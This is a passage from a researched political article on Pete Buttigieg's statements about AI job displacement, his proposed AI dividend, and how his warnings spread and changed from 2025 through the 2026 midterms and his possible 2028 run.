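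- Government could own part of the companies. Trump said in 2026 that he was exploring stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The public would gain if their value rose and lose if it fell.

Saunders expects the hardest fight to be over control. The left would like to spend such a fund on services such as health care and child care, while the right prefers cheques like the ones Alaska pays its residents from oil money. A government that owned shares in AI companies while regulating them and buying their products would also have a financial reason to go easy on them.

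Buttigieg himself said that even a new job may not restore a lost sense of identity. The main objection to the dividend is that a yearly payment would do even less, because it comes without a job. It would also go equally to everyone, so a programmer who had lost a good salary would get the same $1,000 as one who had kept it.

Supporters can reply that an ownership stake gives people more dignity than a benefit does, and that a dividend need not be the only policy. Saunders accepts that being an owner is a kind of status but doubts that it can replace a career somebody has worked for. The reply is strongest if the dividend comes with help finding or creating work, but Buttigieg had not yet said what that help would be.

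### Biden's AI rules and driverless cars

On *All-In*, Palihapitiya criticized AI rules from the Biden years, when Buttigieg served in the government. Buttigieg saw AI as an economic problem, so he answered that the matter was wider than tech policy, much as he had argued in the essay.

In that answer, Buttigieg neither defended the rules nor admitted that they did harm. He could have pointed out that Biden's government had begun to ask about displacement. Its best-known AI measure, an executive order of October 2023, required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. It also told the Labor Department to report on how well federal agencies could support workers displaced by AI, which is very close to the question Buttigieg was asking in 2025. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

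Buttigieg had himself overseen an AI system, the driverless car. His department included the federal road safety agency, which in 2021 ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. At his last public event as secretary, published in the Ford School's *Q&A* (2025), he said of innovation in general that government should support basic research that the market will not fund, then let the market "run with it within safe guardrails".

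That approach suits cars fairly well, because officials can count crashes and the agency can order a recall if a car is dangerous. The agency has no comparable power over jobs. Officials could find that a driverless taxi was safer than a human driver and still have no means of helping the driver who lost work to it. Driverless cars therefore illustrate Buttigieg's claim that safety regulation doesn't address job displacement. They also show a gap in the dividend, which rewards the public for funding research but offers no specific help to drivers.

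### Catastrophic risk

Buttigieg said very little about the risk of an AI catastrophe, such as AI helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping human control. In the essay he called the "physically dangerous or potentially nefarious effects" of AI "obviously enormous" and said they would take great effort and wisdom to manage. He then turned to work, wealth and citizenship. On NPR he mentioned "the apocalyptic scenarios" in passing before saying that the economic effects could be "the most disruptive, the most quickly".

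He gave two reasons for this emphasis. People already talked a lot about the apocalyptic dangers, and he expected economic disruption to arrive sooner. These are reasons for a politician to spend limited airtime on a neglected subject, and neither implies that he thought a catastrophe unlikely. Saunders's description of Washington in 2025 suggests he was right that the subject was neglected.

Some risk researchers would also reject a strict separation between economic and catastrophic dangers. Saunders describes a 2026 survey of 272 experts by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which identified five AI dangers with more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes even after good efforts to reduce them. One was inequality and unemployment and another was the centralization of power, both of which worried Buttigieg.

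Buttigieg called safety regulation important, but he did not say whether he wanted mandatory testing, licences for developers or a power to block the release of a dangerous model. Payments to citizens would not stop a terrorist from misusing an AI model, and he thought nobody could halt AI's development, so protection against that kind of danger would have to come from regulation.

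## How did the remarks spread, and what has he said since?

Most coverage of Buttigieg's 2025 interviews was about subjects other than AI. His AI warning later reached a second, smaller audience, largely because Inskeep wrote about it. In 2026 he repeated the warning without the numbers, and by the autumn AI had become a campaign issue for both parties.

### What the press picked up in 2025

The Advocate, which covers LGBTQ news, covered the *Flagrant* episode as a story about a gay politician holding his own among comedians who joke about gay men. Much of the article is about his family. It quotes him on the "surprise adoption scenario" in which he and his husband, Chasten, became parents of twins without knowing the children's racial background, and on learning to look after his daughter's hair. The article is more than a thousand words long and has two sentences on the AI dividend, which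 is roughly in proportion to the little time the episode spent on AI.

Buttigieg said on the same show that it was "incredibly hard to get attention" when his department finished a road or a bridge. The projects that got the most coverage were those a Republican in Congress had claimed credit for after voting against the money. He praised Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez for being willing to name "bad guys".

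Unlike the dividend, his "A1" joke two weeks later had a named opponent and a punchline that needed no explanation. Mediaite wrote up the MSNBC exchange, and Political Wire passed on the quotation. Readers learned that he thought AI was important and that the education secretary had got its name wrong, but they learned nothing about jobs.

NPR ran the interview on the radio programme *Morning Edition*, in the *Up First* podcast, as a separate podcast episode and as a YouTube video. But according to Inskeep, the audience took note of what Buttigieg said about transgender children in sport and about Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender who died in jail in 2019. The interview also made news for his advice to Democrats. He called the destruction of USAID, the American foreign aid agency, unconscionable, but said his party should not "just tape the pieces together just the way that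 they were".

Inskeep gave no viewing or sharing figures, so this is one host's impression, but it is plausible. People were already arguing fiercely about Epstein and transgender athletes, and reporters could more easily write a headline about a possible presidential candidate criticizing his own party than about a forecast of jobs in 2028.

Buttigieg could also reach people directly through his newsletter, which had more than 967,000 subscribers by August 2026. It may have had far fewer when he published his AI essay in June 2025. By September 2026 the essay's page showed a count of 5,661, presumably likes.

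### The second audience

Inskeep published his post the same week as the interview. It reproduced the AI exchange at length, so people could read the warning on its own.

Inskeep also wrote that Buttigieg was worried about "a power that is beyond the ability of democratic government to contend with". The remark he quoted in support is less bleak. In it, Buttigieg said AI would create "completely novel challenges" for the next American leaders, which even Trump's concentrated power "cannot respond to on today's terms". Buttigieg was saying that current politics was not up to the problem, and he wanted government to come up with answers, but he did not say that democracies would be unable to.

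NPR returned to the warning on 5 August in its segment with Brynjolfsson, which was entirely about AI.

Later in 2025 the warning reached listeners of *The Last Invention*, a podcast series about the race to build advanced AI. In *How Fear Fueled the Race to Build Artificial Intelligence*, published in the series' newsletter, Gregory described being "heartened" by Inskeep's post and asked why people could hear such a warning and think the big news was Epstein. Gregory had worked with Inskeep at NPR, which may have helped the post spread.

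In his newsletter, Gregory quoted Buttigieg on "under-reacting" and on changes bigger and faster than anything since the 17th century, but left out his forecast about entry-level jobs and everything he said about inequality. Gregory then quoted Elon Musk, who told American governors in 2017 that AI was "far more dangerous than nukes". Someone who read only the newsletter could easily conclude that Buttigieg was mainly worried about human survival, not the economy.

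Some effective altruists also noticed the June essay. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most useful ways to do good, and many of its members worry about AI catastrophes. One of them cited Buttigieg's three-to-five-year timeline and his phrase "terrifying challenges", and wondered online whether he privately believed in transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. If so, the commenter reasoned, he might also take catastrophic risks seriously.

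Buttigieg's public writing supported the first part. He had written that AI's effects would rival those of the Industrial Revolution, "only much more quickly", which comes close to the usual definition of transformative AI. The second part does not follow from the first, since someone can expect an enormous economic upheaval without expecting AI to escape human control. The essay's brief remark about AI's physical dangers was better evidence for the second part, though it does not show how likely he thought a catastrophe was.

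### What he said in 2026

In February 2026 Buttigieg talked to Nick Gillespie of the libertarian magazine Reason. According to the magazine's machine-generated transcript, he was "concerned to the point of being skeptical about what AI could bring", but thought it could automate parts of the government bureaucracy. He mentioned IT improvements and the way paperwork moves through government. He also thought technology, used accountably, could lower the cost of health care, where too much of the money goes to administration.

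These are sensible uses of AI, and they suited an audience that wants smaller government. They are also an example of the displacement he had been warning about, because government agencies and insurers will need fewer people to do paperwork if software handles it. He did not say in that answer what should happen to the workers who are no longer needed.

In the interview, Buttigieg also explained the reasoning behind his AI dividend, saying the federal government had "literally created" the internet. Gillespie thought this was overstated because universities and private companies had built so much of it. Both can be right, since federal money funded a lot of the university work. The case for a dividend depends on who paid, so Gillespie's objection weakens it only a little. The objection would be stronger if private money had covered most of the early cost.

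Buttigieg spoke at Carleton College in Minnesota on 28 April to about 900 people in the chapel and more than 1,000 alumni on a livestream. *Secretary Pete Buttigieg and President Alison Byerly* (Jandora, 2026) lists AI among the topics but quotes nothing he said about it. It gives more space to immigration enforcement, the Middle East and his fear that Democrats would win without recognizing "how much has changed".

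He made his fullest AI comments of the year in the Harvard Political Review interview. "Nobody truly knows exactly how much change is coming and how quickly," he said. He expected "at minimum" as much job disruption as the industrial Midwest went through when he was growing up, and "potentially much more than that".

This forecast is more cautious than the one he made on NPR in July 2025, when he said AI might be ten or a hundred times as disruptive as the loss of car jobs. This time he used the Midwest's experience as the lower limit, and gave no upper limit and no figure for entry-level jobs. His timeline had hardly changed. He said the change might come quickly enough to affect current college students by the time they graduated. Most students enrolled in the spring of 2026 will have graduated by mid-2029, when the period he gave on NPR ends.

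His most useful addition was that the best policy responses "scale with the level of disruption that AI is going to cause". Unemployment insurance already works this way, because spending on it rises automatically when more people lose their jobs and falls when they find new ones. Such a policy suits someone who is unsure how bad things will get, because it costs little if the sceptics are right and, if Amodei is right, provides help without Congress having to pass a new law in the middle of a crisis.

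Buttigieg wanted to pay for this cushion with the wealth AI creates. But competition between AI companies could keep their prices and profits low while employers used the cheap software to cut staff. A fund that depended on AI profits would then be small when people needed it most.

### More detailed plans from other Democrats

Other Democrats published plans for AI dividends during the 2026 campaign. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) describes a House candidate's proposal for direct payments that would start "if and when AI meaningfully displaces American workers". Bores compared the payments to fire insurance, which people buy without expecting their house to burn down.

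Bores's trigger is closer to Buttigieg's principle than the dividend Buttigieg suggested on *Flagrant*, which would rise with AI wealth whether or not anyone had lost work. But somebody would have to decide when AI, rather than high interest rates or a recession, had displaced enough workers. Economists with excellent payroll data were still arguing about this in late 2026. A simpler trigger, such as the unemployment rate, would avoid that argument but miss young people who take a worse job or never get hired in their field.

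In Michigan, Abdul El-Sayed's Senate campaign proposed that the public own half of the AI companies and receive an annual dividend. Abdul for Senate's *First, Do No Harm* (2026) cites Amodei's forecast about entry-level white-collar jobs and recalls how automation devastated the state's car industry in the 1980s. Buttigieg had made almost the same case on NPR, using the 1990s as his example. The similarity doesn't show that El-Sayed got the argument from him, since Amodei's forecast was famous by then and any Michigan politician talking about automation is likely to bring up cars.

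In his remarks to Reason and the Harvard Political Review, Buttigieg did not specify the size of a payment, what would trigger it or a tax to fund it. He had said more since the essay, as he promised, but these two candidates had given more detail.

### The autumn of 2026 and the midterms

AI became a much bigger political story in September 2026, after leading AI executives publicly warned about the dangers of their technology. Associated Press' *While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026) reported that Trump was playing down the need to slow development. Stokel-Walker's *Where the candidates stand on AI* (2026) reported that the executives' calls for regulation felt like a "Trojan horse" to Vice President JD Vance.

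On Sunday 13 September, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said he wanted solutions but would "resist Congress jumping in and imposing some sort of emergency moratorium" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). Buttigieg responded the same day, in a clip posted by the journalist Aaron Rupar (2026). He said he was shocked to hear Johnson warn against moving too quickly, and added, "You know what is moving quickly? AI." He called it "deeply dangerous" for Congress to do nothing and asked what its members had "been doing this entire time".

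Five days later, the House had gone home until after the elections, McDaniel (2026) reported for NPR in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*.

He had made the same complaint about slow politicians in 2025, but his essay then blamed both parties. In the clip, seven weeks before an election, he criticized Speaker Johnson, a Republican. He was following the advice he gave on *Flagrant* about naming opponents, and naming one makes for a better clip than criticizing everybody. He did not say in the clip what Congress should pass, or whether he would support the moratorium that Johnson opposed.

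Stokel-Walker cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll published on election day, 3 November, in which 42 percent of registered voters said limiting data centre construction was very important or the most important issue to them. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills blamed on data centres, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026).

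The poll is weak evidence that voters had come to share Buttigieg's view. A person can oppose a data centre because of its noise or its effect on electricity bills without expecting AI to take anyone's job. And voters who call an issue very important may still choose a candidate for other reasons.

Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. Buttigieg's criticism that Congress is failing to act will then also apply to his own party, although Trump can still veto bills.

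### His position on running in 2028

Buttigieg has moved closer to a second presidential campaign without announcing one. In February 2026 he told Reason he was "a long way from any kind of decision like that". Asked at an event in Des Moines in July whether he would rule out running, he answered "Nope", according to *Pete Buttigieg keeps 2028 White House bid on the table* (Grinstein, 2026). By early August he was "more inclined than not", according to the headline of WJR's *Buttigieg On Potential Presidential Run* (2026). *Pete Buttigieg returns to South Carolina* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that he visited the state later that month while considering a campaign.

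*Buttigieg gambles on a different path for 2028* (Thompson and Otterbein, 2026) reports that he had visited 37 states since leaving government. Democrats in close races welcomed his help while resisting offers from Kamala Harris, Gavin Newsom and Ocasio-Cortez. David Axelrod, a former senior aide to Barack Obama, told Thompson and Otterbein that Buttigieg could give the party a "forward-looking vision". The article does not mention AI, though it would be an obvious subject for such a vision.

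On 1 December, Stokel-Walker included Buttigieg among eight leading potential candidates in the series *2028: The AI Election*. Another article in the series is headlined "Voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown". If he runs, Buttigieg will probably have to say whether he thinks a slowdown is possible. On NPR, he ruled out stopping AI altogether but left that question open.
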